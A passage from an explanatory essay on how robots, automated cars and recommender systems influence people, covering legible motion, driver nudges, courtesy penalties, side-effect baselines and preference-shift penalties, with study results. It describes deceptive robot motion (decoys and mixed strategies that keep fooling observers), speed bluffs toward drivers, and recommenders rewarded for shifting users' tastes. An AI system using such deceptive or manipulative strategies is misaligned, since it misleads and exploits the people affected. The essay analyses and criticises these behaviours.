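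The formula does not limit how far the hand can swing. Swinging it 30 centimetres to the right would raise the probability to 99.8%, though a person watching might conclude that the robot was broken. This is another case of model exploitation, but the model being exploited is of the observer's beliefs rather than the driver's actions. Dragan and Srinivasa prevent it with a trust region, which here is a cap on how inefficient the path may become.

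### How well people read the robot

The first experiment used videos of three characters: a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a person with their head cropped out. The researchers recruited 432 people online. Some drew the path they expected, then rated how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the character's goal.

On average, people rated the straight path 0.8 points closer to their expectations on a seven-point scale, and they inferred the goal better from the curved path. A score combining speed and correctness averaged 6.75 for the curved path and 5.73 for the straight one, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. But the difference between the paths accounted for only about 2% of the variation in each measure.

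With HERB, people didn't find the straight path more predictable. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach, and got five different answers. One thought its large hand would knock over the other bottle, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The planner used a single definition of efficiency for everybody, as the 2016 Berkeley car used one set of weights for every driver.

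A second experiment, with 297 usable responses, tested seven caps on how far the dot could depart from the straight path. Legibility rose as the cap increased to 40, then stopped improving. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the first half of a path with a cap of 320 were less confident about its goal than those who saw one with a cap of 40, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither goal.

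Legibility also depends on where the observer stands. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that earlier planners assumed the observer could see everything the robot did, and they add the observer's viewpoint to the model. This matters on a road, where a driver can easily see a neighbouring car move sideways but may struggle to tell whether a car 80 metres ahead is slowing down.

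### Oncoming cars that slow or speed up

Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles*, tested small changes in an automated car's speed in a driving simulator in Delft. Nineteen drivers waited to turn left behind a truck. When the truck pulled away, it revealed the automated car 80 metres away, which would reach them in 4.5 or 5.5 seconds. The car had the right of way, and each driver had to decide whether to turn in front of it or wait.

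In some trials the car kept a constant speed. In others it performed a *nudge*, either braking at 4 metres per second squared for one second and then accelerating back to its original speed, or accelerating first and then braking. In longer versions, it braked or accelerated for two seconds and kept its new speed. Each driver made 200 decisions that counted, for a total of 3,800.

The table shows the fitted effects as probabilities for a driver who would have turned first 50% of the time if the car had kept a constant speed.

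| What the car did | Probability that the driver turned first |
|---|---|
| Kept a constant speed | 50% |
| Slowed for 1 second, then recovered | 62% |
| Sped up for 1 second, then recovered | 47% |
| Slowed for 2 seconds | 82% |
| Sped up for 2 seconds | 31% |

The brief acceleration had no detectable effect (p = 0.35), while the other three changes did (p < 0.001 for each). The longer slowing worked best, but it also made drivers who turned first take about a quarter of a second longer to decide. Drivers pressed a button for "confusing, weird, or unintuitive" behaviour by far the most often for the longer slowing, and slightly more often for the brief slowing than for constant speed.

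The participants were 22 to 28 years old, 16 of them were men, and all came from one university campus. The car followed a script, so the study measured reactions to movements chosen in advance, not to a planner that searches for them. Zgonnikov and colleagues decline to recommend nudges for real cars, partly because other researchers have found that ambiguous signals can do harm.

### Four ways to ask for a gap

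*Coming In!* (Lee, Britten and colleagues, 2023) compared four signals that a car might use to ask for a place in a crowded lane. Several of the researchers worked at Motional, a company that develops automated cars. Fourteen people wore virtual-reality headsets and sat in a moving car, 20 metres behind the one in front. They didn't drive, but pressed a button if they noticed a request from the car in the next lane and wanted to let it in.

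The requesting car used its turn signal either alone or after tilting its body by 2.5 degrees, shifting 0.75 metres sideways, or drawing level with the gap. Everybody let the car in when it shifted sideways. It got in 54% of the time with the turn signal alone, and 46% of the time with each of the other two movements. These percentages fit 13 people, not 14, so one person's answers may be missing.

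The sideways shift scored highest for recognition, clarity and aggressiveness. One participant was angry that the car tried to come in without enough room, and others felt unsafe. People pressed the button only if they noticed the request and agreed to it, so the success rates don't show how many understood the request but refused it. Pressing a button is also easier than braking in heavy traffic.

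### The same formula with a false goal

This kind of influence seems more acceptable than pushing in because the movement conveys something true, works by being noticed, and leaves the person free to choose, although the mathematics does not guarantee any of these.

Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014), in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, studied robots that conceal their goal. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, give the method in full. The planner keeps the same model of the observer but maximises the probability of a decoy:

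choose the path that maximises ∫ P(decoy goal | path up to t) dt

In the bottle example, a hand reaching for the right bottle would first swing left. When the hand was half a unit left of the middle, the observer would give the left bottle a 73% probability. When the researchers showed 120 people videos of a real robot arm, a decoy movement misled far more of them than a direct reach did. Some of those it fooled explained that going left would have been an inefficient way to reach the bottle on the right, which is the reasoning the legibility formula assumes.

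Whether a legible movement gives a true impression therefore depends on the planner's objective. A planner that is rewarded when observers correctly infer the robot's goal will inform them. One that is rewarded only when a driver slows down, like the Berkeley car in the user study, will create whichever impression, true or false, its model predicts will slow the driver more.

It is also harder to judge whether a car's motion is truthful than whether a hand's is. The hand's goal is fixed before it moves, but a merging car may plan to enter if the driver makes room and to back off otherwise. When the car shifts sideways, it accurately shows that its goal is to enter the gap. But the driver may think the car will merge regardless, and brake to avoid a crash. The car then benefits partly from the driver's mistaken belief that it was committed to merging.

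### Noticing the movement but not its purpose

A legible movement affects only people who see it, but this doesn't distinguish it from covert influence, because a decoy must also be seen to work. A person may see the movement and still not notice why the robot moved that way.

Dragan and colleagues had 12 people play a game in which they tried to grab a bottle before the robot could reach it. After two rounds of direct reaching, the robot used a decoy movement. Seven people thought it had deceived them on purpose. The other five thought the deception was unintentional, and three of them explained the movement by the mechanics of the arm, such as its need to stretch out. After the decoy, people rated the robot higher as an opponent but lower on trustworthiness. By contrast, in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), Dragan found that predictable and legible motion tended to increase people's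 trust and comfort when they worked with a robot.

A stricter test is whether the influence would still work on people who understood it. The honest curved reach passes this test, since someone who knows that the robot exaggerates towards its goal can recognise the goal sooner. A simple decoy failed it in an online study with 51 people and six rounds, where a dot that always pointed to the wrong goal fooled everybody at first but was much less successful by the last round.

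A dot that mixed misleading and legible motion still fooled people after they had experience with it. It used a decoy in the first round, then chose between the two kinds of motion at random. It fooled more people overall than a dot that used the decoy every time or one whose path kept both goals equally likely. Its legible rounds apparently kept people believing its movements, so the next decoy worked. Dragan and colleagues expect that over many more rounds people would be right about half the time, as if guessing. So a signal isn't necessarily honest just because people keep responding to it.

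The Delft nudges are a difficult case because their designers meant them to be subtle. Zgonnikov and colleagues fitted the drivers' decisions with models in which a driver gathers noisy evidence for going or waiting until one side reaches a threshold. The best model used only the car's distance and its *time to arrival*, which is how soon it would arrive at its current speed. Adding a separate reaction to braking didn't improve the fit. Drivers may therefore have responded to a gap that looked larger, without reading the slowing as a message. The researchers caution that the simulator's limited picture quality and the long distance may have made braking hard to see.

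### Whether the person can refuse

A person who sees a robot reaching for the right-hand bottle can take the left one, wait or get in the way. The robot's motion informs them without making any of these options worse. A car that moves partly into a driver's path also informs the driver, but it makes carrying on more dangerous. The driver may understand perfectly what the car will do and still have little choice, which in Carroll and colleagues' terms is closer to coercion than to persuasion.

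In the virtual-reality study by Lee and colleagues, one participant said she would let an automated car in more often because it couldn't tell that she objected. She was free to refuse but doubted that refusing would work, which shows how drivers can have less of a choice even without a threat. The choice is real only if the car detects a refusal and backs off, and drivers know that it will.

Freedom to choose isn't enough, though. People in the bottle game could reach for either bottle, but the decoy gave them a bad reason to choose the wrong one. The value of their choice therefore depended on whether what they had seen was true.

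### When a car slows without yielding

The brief slowing in the Delft study is a difficult case for these ideas because the car had no plan to yield. It followed the same speed profile whether or not the driver turned. Zgonnikov and colleagues call their nudges "ambiguous by design" because a short yielding signal is immediately followed by an assertion of priority.

The slowing can be called a bluff because the driver seems to have more time to turn than is really available. When the car is slowest, its time to arrival is 1.1 to 1.8 seconds longer than if it had kept a constant speed, but it then accelerates and reaches the junction only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds late. If an observer thinks the car's goal is either "yield" or "keep going", the slowing acts as a decoy by raising the probability of "yield", the wrong goal. A driver who turns because the car seems to be yielding does so in front of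 a car that is speeding up.

The other answer is that the car is signalling to a hesitant driver to go now or wait. The car loses a little time, and the driver gets a slightly larger gap. Zgonnikov and colleagues present the manoeuvre in a similar way, as a means for a car to reduce its uncertainty about what the driver will do without changing its own plans much. Human drivers make similar offers, and the Berkeley car that backed up slightly at a crossing did give the other driver room to go first. On this view the manoeuvre is not a lie, because slowing briefly is not a promise to stop. If the fitted model is right, drivers may not have taken it as one.

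A driver who turns because a temporary change in speed made the gap look bigger has still been misled, even if the car sent no message. The manoeuvre would be easier to defend if the car were really offering to let the driver go. It could slow briefly, stay slow if the driver starts to turn, and speed up only if the driver waits. The first second would look the same as in the Delft experiment, but the slowing would truthfully show that the driver could go. The car in the experiment accelerated whatever the driver did, so its manoeuvre was closer to a bluff.

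If many automated cars slowed without making room, drivers might learn to distrust slowing in general, and it would be harder for other cars to show that they were yielding.

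## Courteous cars that pay for the inconvenience they cause

The 2016 Berkeley car cut in on drivers because its objective gave no weight to the braking it caused. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, proposed to add that weight. Their group included Anca Dragan, who had worked on the Berkeley car and on legible motion. They observed that as planners got better at predicting people, cars that had been too cautious were becoming too aggressive. Their remedy keeps the leader-follower planner, with its model of the driver, and changes only what the car optimises:

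car's total cost = own cost + λ × max(0, D − D₀)

D is the driver's cost under the car's plan, and D₀ is the lowest cost the driver could have had in some alternative world. The difference is the inconvenience the car causes, and λ sets how much weight the car gives it. Because of the max, only losses count, and the car gets no credit for leaving the driver better off. Sun and colleagues justify this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains. The theory supports giving losses more weight than gains, but not ignoring gains altogether.

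Suppose the driver in the merge example is certain to brake if the car cuts in. Braking has a cost of 3 for the driver and driving undisturbed has a cost of 0, so the inconvenience is 3. The car's cost is then 0 + 3λ for cutting in and 4 for waiting, so it waits once λ exceeds 4/3. At λ = 1, the car weighs the driver's cost equally with its own and still cuts in, because 3 is less than 4. Above 4/3, it waits even though cutting in would give the two of them a lower combined cost. If braking had a cost of 50 for the driver, the car would wait at any λ above 0.08.

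A real planner can also change how it merges. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, raising λ made the car leave a larger gap, until the driver behind no longer had to brake. When that driver was going slightly faster, the courteous car slowed down and merged behind them instead.

### Three worlds to compare with

The "alternative world" could mean several things, and Sun and colleagues tried three:

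- The car is not on the road.
- The car is there only to help, and does whatever is best for the driver.
- The car carries on as before, for example by holding its speed.

All three give the same result for a lane change, because the driver continues undisturbed in each. They differ when a driver wants to turn right onto a road where the automated car is approaching from the left. Suppose waiting costs the driver 3, letting the driver out costs the car 4, and λ is 2.

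| Alternative world | Driver's cost in that world | Car's total if it goes first | Car's total if it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car absent | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Car wholly helpful | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Car continues as before | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The car yields in the first two cases and goes first in the third, as it did in the simulations. In the third case the driver has to wait anyway, so going first adds no inconvenience, and no value of λ would make the car yield.

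The cut-off at zero causes this difference. D₀ is fixed within a single decision, and subtracting a fixed number from every plan's cost doesn't change which plan has the lowest cost. If the alternative is a wholly helpful car, the driver's cost can never fall below D₀, so the cut-off never applies. The car then chooses exactly as if its objective included λ times the driver's whole cost. Sun and colleagues rejected that simpler objective because, they argued, it penalises the car for costs it didn't cause and could make it too cautious. Their helpful-car version has the same problem, and the car-absent version avoids it only where the car's presence could make the driver better off.

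The third version avoids it but favors whatever the car is already doing. Traffic rules would usually give the car priority in the right-turn case, so the result looks fair there. But suppose the car has already started to drift into the driver's lane. If it continues, the driver has to brake, so D₀ is 3 and completing the merge counts as no inconvenience.

*Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (2023) argues that "doing nothing" isn't a neutral comparison for road users, because even stopping is an action that affects others. It proposes prescribing a consistent set of default actions for everyone. If traffic rules supplied the default, a car couldn't improve its baseline by starting to drift.

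### A car that backs up to block another

In another simulation, an obstacle blocks the car's side of a two-way road, so the car has to use the oncoming lane to get around it. A selfish car goes first and makes the oncoming driver brake, while a courteous one waits. Sun and colleagues then put a third vehicle behind the car and used the wholly helpful car as the baseline. With a high enough λ, the car backed up to keep the third vehicle out of the oncoming driver's way, and went around the obstacle only after that driver had passed.

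Nobody had programmed that manoeuvre. The objective measured inconvenience against a car that would do anything for the driver, so staying out of the way counted as causing inconvenience, and the car had a reason to help. The objective also gave no weight to the third vehicle, so the car incurred no penalty for blocking it. The researchers call the behaviour collaborative but doubt that it would be practical on real roads. They also admit that being courteous to everyone becomes hard when many people share the road.

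### The same choice in research on side effects

Researchers who study unwanted side effects of AI systems have faced the same choice of baseline. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues consider an AI agent that is rewarded for a task and penalized according to how far its surroundings deviate from a baseline. They compare three baselines, each of which can go wrong.

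The *starting-state* baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. In a simulated restaurant, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so an agent penalised for irreversible changes from this baseline may take the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it. A courtesy term that uses this baseline could give a car a reason to stop a neighbouring driver from slowing down for an exit.

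The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never done anything. In one example, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would destroy it. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward.

The *stepwise inaction* baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action only. It prevented both of these behaviours in the researchers' small grid simulations. But they point out that for an agent driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Coffee would spill in the crash, so the agent is not penalised for spilling it.

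The third of Sun and colleagues' worlds is a stepwise baseline and could have the same fault. A car that holds its last steering command on a bend may leave its lane, and almost any plan is courteous by comparison. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better default, but say that such defaults are hard to define for tasks in general. A baseline for people's preferences is even harder to define, because it has to specify what they would otherwise have come to want.

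### Courtesy in recorded lane changes

Sun and colleagues also tested whether human drivers behave as if they had a courtesy term. They took 153 left lane changes on Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California, from a public dataset of vehicles filmed from nearby buildings. They used inverse reinforcement learning on 100 of them to fit two objectives. The first covered speed, smoothness, distance to the target lane and closeness to other cars, and the second added courtesy. On the remaining 53 lane changes, the objective with courtesy produced paths that were closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind.

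This is evidence that people don't change lanes by the purely selfish formula in the test. It's weaker evidence that they care about others, because a driver may leave a large gap out of fear of being hit from behind, and the formula described that danger only crudely. Adding courtesy also raised the fitted weight on smooth acceleration more than a hundredfold and lowered the weight on speed by a similar factor, both relative to the weight on reaching the lane. Some of the better fit may therefore come from smoother driving in general.

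The researchers don't think λ has to match human behaviour. They suggest that a designer might set it higher than it is for human drivers, particularly when the car has no passengers.

### Weighing the other driver's reward directly

Psychologists measure how much people care about others' outcomes with *social value orientation*. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, express it as an angle φ:

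utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × the other driver's reward

A driver with an angle of 0° is selfish, one at 45° is "prosocial" (counts both rewards equally) and one at 90° is purely altruistic. A driver at −45° is competitive and wants to do better than the other driver.

In the merge example, the car's penalty is 3 sin φ for cutting in and 4 cos φ for waiting. The car waits when tan φ exceeds 4/3, or when φ is above about 53°, so tan φ plays the same role as λ. A prosocial car, with φ at 45°, cuts in. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) combines a courtesy term with this angle but limits the angle to 45°, and a car with that limit would always cut in here.

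The angle requires no comparison with an alternative world, and it gives the car credit for helping. In the right-turn example, a car with an angle above 53° lets the driver out, whatever the car was doing before. But the formula needs separate rewards for each driver, and *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) points out that some rewards, such as avoiding a collision, are shared by both drivers.

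Schwarting and colleagues used the angle mainly to predict people. They tested it on 92 recorded merges on US Highway 101. Compared with a baseline that treated other cars as obstacles keeping to their lanes, modeling drivers as selfish players in a game reduced the prediction error by about 5%. Using the best fixed angles reduced it by 18%, and continually updating the angles reduced it by 25%. Merging drivers were more competitive than the others. This is compatible with the Interstate 80 result, which came from a comparison with a selfish formula, not with other drivers.

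The estimated angle can change within seconds. In one merge, a driver looked selfish while leaving no gap, prosocial after dropping back, and selfish again once the other car was in. The angle may describe what a driver is doing at that moment more than how much they care about others.

A planner can also use its estimate of how selfish each driver is to decide whom to inconvenience. In a simulated left turn, the automated car waited for two selfish drivers to pass, then turned in the gap that a third, altruistic driver had opened. Unless the car's objective includes the inconvenience it causes other drivers, those who give way most readily will have to do so most often.

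### Taking the car out of the scene

In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) applied the car-absent comparison to whole streams of traffic. They trained automated cars to choose routes through simulated cities. Each car's penalty is its own travel time plus a weight times its *marginal cost*. To calculate the marginal cost, they ran the same simulated day again without that car and added up the differences in everyone else's travel times. Unlike the courtesy term, this sum has no cut-off, so a car's penalty falls when it saves others time.

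In the Ingolstadt network, with 40% of the cars automated, selfish routing made other vehicles' trips 1.7% longer. The marginal-cost penalty cut that increase to 1.1%, and the automated cars' own trips were also shorter on average than under selfish routing. Weighting the penalty more heavily could help human drivers more, but the automated cars and the system as a whole did worse.

Removing cars one at a time would take four million extra runs for 400 cars and 10,000 simulated days, so the researchers also tried applying the penalty only to the cars with the most influence, and got similar results. Because the comparison keeps everyone else's route fixed, it measures how much a car delays people but not whether it leads them to choose a different road.

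Measuring a car's effect by removing it can miss the effect if another car would have caused it alone. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a car waiting to turn left while two vehicles approach. Either vehicle alone would make it wait, so removing one changes nothing, and the test rates both as irrelevant. Adding each vehicle separately to an empty road reveals both effects. By the same reasoning, two automated cars could both have a courtesy cost of zero when either alone would force a driver to brake. Sun and colleagues treat all the cars under one controller as a single car, which solves the problem within a fleet but not between competing companies.

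In *VehicleArena*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) change the car's driver rather than removing the car. They ran each scene of simulated city traffic first with the simulator's standard driver, then with each of nine AI language models. In scenes with several AI-driven cars, a smaller share of surrounding vehicles reached their destinations with every model than with the standard driver, including two models that never had a collision. The standard-driver baseline seems closer to what other drivers can reasonably expect, which is ordinary driving from the cars around them rather than an empty road.

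### Steering that costs the driver nothing

The courtesy term measures how much worse off the driver is, not whether the car has steered them. If a driver doesn't mind which of two lanes to use, a car can block one and push the driver into the other with almost no courtesy penalty. A bluff that makes the driver brake adds the same penalty of 3 as an honest signal that does so. The term also leaves out effects on what the driver will expect next week, since the planner in the simulations looked only one second ahead.

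In *SACSoN*, Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2023) directly penalise an indoor robot for changing a person's behaviour. The robot predicts the person's path twice, once assuming it follows its own plan and once assuming it has stopped to give way. The penalty is the average squared distance between the two paths. In 15 test runs, the robot collided with people once, while a version without this penalty collided with them 20 times. However, the robot with the penalty was also penalised for coming too close to people, so the test doesn't show how much each penalty contributed.

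A penalty on all change in a person's behavior also discourages welcome influence. It would penalize a robot for moving aside and letting someone take a shorter path, whereas the courtesy term would not. The baseline is a stopped robot, which can also be in the way, so the person may already be walking around it. Hirose and colleagues mention the robot's complete absence as another possible baseline.

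Both methods depend on a model of how people respond, the same kind that lets a planner steer them. Hirose and colleagues improved theirs by collecting data with a robot they had trained to approach people. Without that data, the robot collided with people eight times and reached its goal in only two-thirds of the runs.

For the courteous car, an error in the driver's estimated cost matters as much as an error in the predicted response. Suppose braking has a true cost of 6 for the driver, but the model estimates it at 3. With λ at 1, the car calculates a total cost of 3 for cutting in and 4 for waiting, so it cuts in, although the true total is 6. Such errors may be systematic if the model infers the driver's costs from how people drive. Drivers who brake early because they are used to cars cutting in can look like drivers who don't mind braking, and the car would then cut in on them more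 often.

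## Recommender systems that shift users' preferences

The courtesy term penalizes a car for leaving a driver worse off according to the driver's existing preferences, but a recommender can change its users' preferences. People who have come to like what their feed offers will click more and may be happier with it, so by their new preferences nothing has gone wrong. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way for designers to predict such changes before releasing a recommender, and to train one that avoids them.

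### Why some tastes are worth more engagement

Suppose a feed shows a user either gardening or politics each day for ten days. The user's engagement is 5 a day with gardening and 4 with politics, in invented units, but each day of politics increases their interest in it, which raises that engagement by 1, up to a maximum of 8. A recommender that maximizes only today's engagement shows gardening every day, for a total of 50. One that maximizes the ten-day total shows politics from the start, because it predicts 4, 5, 6 and 7 on the first four days and 8 on each of the other six, for a total of 70.

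The change in taste helps the recommender as a driver's braking helps a merging car, but the benefit takes time to appear. Over two days, politics would yield 9, compared with 10 for gardening.

Carroll and colleagues give several reasons why one taste might be worth more to a platform than another. The platform may have more content for it, or people who feel strongly about a subject may engage more. Predictable users are also easier to satisfy. These differences give a recommender an incentive to influence users' tastes if developers train it for long-term engagement, usually by reinforcement learning. Companies including YouTube and Meta have published work on such training.

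### Simulating a recommender before release

Carroll and colleagues describe a user's preferences as a list of numbers, u, and each post as a list of the same length, x. The user's engagement with a post is u·x, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The designer then proceeds as follows:

1. Collect records of the posts that earlier recommenders offered and the ones that users picked.
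2. Train a neural network to take a user's history and estimate what their preferences will be next.
3. Use a fixed formula, the *choice model*, to turn those preferences into a prediction of which post the user will pick. Adjust the network until its predictions match the recorded picks.
4. Start from a user's history and let the new recommender make an offer. Draw a simulated pick, add both to the history, and repeat.

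Many runs of the last step show where the new recommender would probably take people's preferences.

The choice model resembles the formula for drivers' manoeuvres. The probability that someone picks a post is proportional to the post's share of the offer times exp(β × u·x), where β again sets how consistently the person chooses what suits them best. Designers have to assume this formula because nobody can observe a preference directly. If someone picks political posts slightly more often than gardening posts, they may have a mild preference and choose consistently, or a strong one and choose erratically. It is hard to tell which from the records alone.

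Carroll and colleagues tested an incorrect model of how users choose in simulation, and their estimates of users' preferences were still close to the best possible estimates. The incorrect model also predicted users' choices less well, which would give a designer working with real users some warning that the model was wrong.

Earlier recommenders may already have pushed existing users' preferences to extremes, and a forecast that starts from today would use those extremes as its baseline. Carroll and colleagues therefore describe a second procedure, which uses a person's later choices to estimate what their preferences were when they joined, then simulates a different recommender from that point on.

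### Measuring how far preferences have moved

Ordinary engagement scores don't measure changes in a user's preferences, so a recommender that completely replaced those preferences would still score well if the user stayed engaged. Carroll and colleagues add an induced-change penalty based on *safe shifts*, which are changes that the designer has some reason to trust. Safe shifts define a trust region, and the penalty grows as the user's preferences move away from it.

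To calculate the distance, take the posts that the user picks under the new recommender. Add up how engaging they are to the user as the recommender has changed them, and subtract how engaging the same posts would be to the user after a safe shift:

D = Σ expected value of (xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ)

Here xₜ is the post picked at step t, uₜ is the user's preferences at that step, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is what those preferences would have been under the safe shift.

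The simplest safe shift is no shift, which makes the user's *initial preferences* the baseline. In the gardening example, ten days of politics bring in 70 from the changed user but only 40 from the user as they were on the first day, so D is 30. D is 0 for ten days of gardening. If we subtract a fraction λ of D from the recommender's score, politics scores 70 − 30λ and gardening scores 50, so gardening scores higher once λ exceeds ⅔.

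The other baseline is the *natural preference shift*, since tastes also change without a recommender. Ideally, this would be the change in a user who could see everything on offer and fully controlled how their preferences developed. No such users exist, so Carroll and colleagues approximate it with the preferences someone would develop under a recommender that picks posts at random.

The penalised recommender maximises a weighted sum of three scores for the posts that users pick: engagement under the users' actual preferences, their initial preferences, and their natural preferences. It scores highest when users pick posts that would have appealed to them under all three sets of preferences.

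### Results with simulated users

The researchers tested the method on simulated users because checking the estimates required knowing the users' true preferences. Each user's taste was an angle, and everyone started near 130°. The researchers assumed that users tend to adopt tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, an idea they adapted from an economic theory of chosen preferences. Users with tastes near 80° and 270° also made more predictable choices, so a recommender could gain more from them.

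The reinforcement-learning recommender moved nearly all users' preferences into one region. The short-sighted recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly. Under the random recommender, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

| Recommender | Engagement | Same posts, initial preferences | Same posts, natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
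| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

On the sum of the three scores, the reinforcement-learning recommender did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than the penalised reinforcement-learning recommender. The first gap shows the effect of the incentive to influence users. Long-term training raised engagement by 31%, but users ended up choosing posts that would have held almost no interest for them earlier.

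The second gap is less informative, because the researchers trained the penalised recommender to maximise the same sum they used to judge it, with equal weight on each part. Its high score shows that the training worked, but not that the sum is a good measure of users' interests. The penalty also reduced engagement. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but 5.28 is about 30% below the 7.49 of unpenalised reinforcement learning, and a company might not accept that. The penalised recommender's posts suited users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28), so it was partly serving preferences that users no longer held.

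In practice, designers would have to train and evaluate the recommender with the learned model of users. When the researchers did this, the model ranked the recommenders in the right order but greatly overestimated the sum for the unpenalised one, at 7.17 instead of 3.36. Its estimate of engagement was close (6.49 instead of 6.40), and most of the error came from natural preferences, which it scored at 1.48 instead of −1.83. A designer could have used the model to choose between two recommenders, but not to decide whether either was acceptable.

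Carroll and colleagues chose a simulated setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to shift users' preferences, and they acknowledge that this wouldn't happen in every real setting. Real preferences probably also depend on beliefs about the world, which the simulated users didn't have. Any list of safe shifts leaves out some harmless ones, so the method penalises those too.

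### Experiments on real feeds

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first instead of the usual ranked feed. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that this substantially reduced users' time on both platforms but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* reports that other experiments in the same project, which reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts, didn't change attitudes either. Garcia (2023) concluded in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* that the results show the limits of trying to depolarise people by changing their feeds.

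A later experiment suggests why turning off a ranked feed might show no effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users of X to its ranked feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. Their party loyalty and hostility to the other party didn't change.

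Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on views or engagement. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. Those who switched to the ranked feed started following more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. If so, the Meta study may have found no effect because it turned ranking off for people it had already changed. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment and may have differed in other ways.

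#### Changing the ranking itself

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight kinds of antidemocratic or hostile content, such as opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and the researchers counted a post as hostile if it contained at least four. Participants saw their ordinary feeds for three days. For the next week, the extension moved hostile posts down for some participants and inserted more of them for others.

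People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale of 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95% intervals running from close to zero to more than 4 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in American partisan hostility. People's anger and sadness also changed by about 4 to 5 points out of 100 while they were reading, but these changes had faded by the final survey. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so most of the influence was covert in at least that sense.

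The longest of these experiments, described in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, ran for six months. During the 2024 election, 9,386 people on three platforms received either their usual feeds or one of five alternative rankings. The alternatives reduced polarisation without reducing engagement.

Researchers could control the whole ranking on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes their eight-week experiment with 2,000 users around the same election. Compared with a chronological feed, one ranked by predicted engagement showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80% more after it. People given the engagement-ranked feed came to see their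 network as more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. But they didn't significantly change what they posted, liked or shared.

#### Whether the shifts pay for themselves

These experiments show that feeds can change political views, feelings and perceptions of other people, but none shows that a deployed recommender shifts people's preferences because doing so raises engagement.

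X's ranked feed comes closest to showing the influence incentive, since engagement and conservative views rose together. But a ranking that picked popular posts would produce the same pattern. Posts in the ranked feed had several times as many likes as those in the chronological feed and were more often conservative, so their popularity could have raised engagement while their politics changed people's views as a side effect. The ranking code that X released also scores posts by predicted immediate reactions, which doesn't directly reward changing users' tastes to increase later engagement.

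To show that the incentive affects a recommender, researchers would need evidence that people engage more with the same feed after their views shift. They would also need evidence that the recommender picks posts partly because such shifts make people engage more, perhaps from comparing versions trained for short-term and long-term engagement.

The other experiments provide little sign of such a benefit. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in reposts, likes or time spent, and hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones. The final version of their study, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025), did find slightly lower engagement in the less hostile feeds, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. That would give a platform a reason to show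 hostile posts, but not necessarily to make people more hostile. On Bluesky, users' perceptions changed but their own activity didn't. A benefit might still appear over years, but no experiment has run that long.

The experiments also didn't measure preferences in Carroll and colleagues' sense, which is how much a user would value each kind of post. They measured warmth towards a party, which is an attitude, and opinions about a war, which mix beliefs with values. The new accounts that X users followed are probably the closest evidence of a change in preferences, though some people may have followed an activist simply because the ranked feed showed them the account.

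### No feed is neutral

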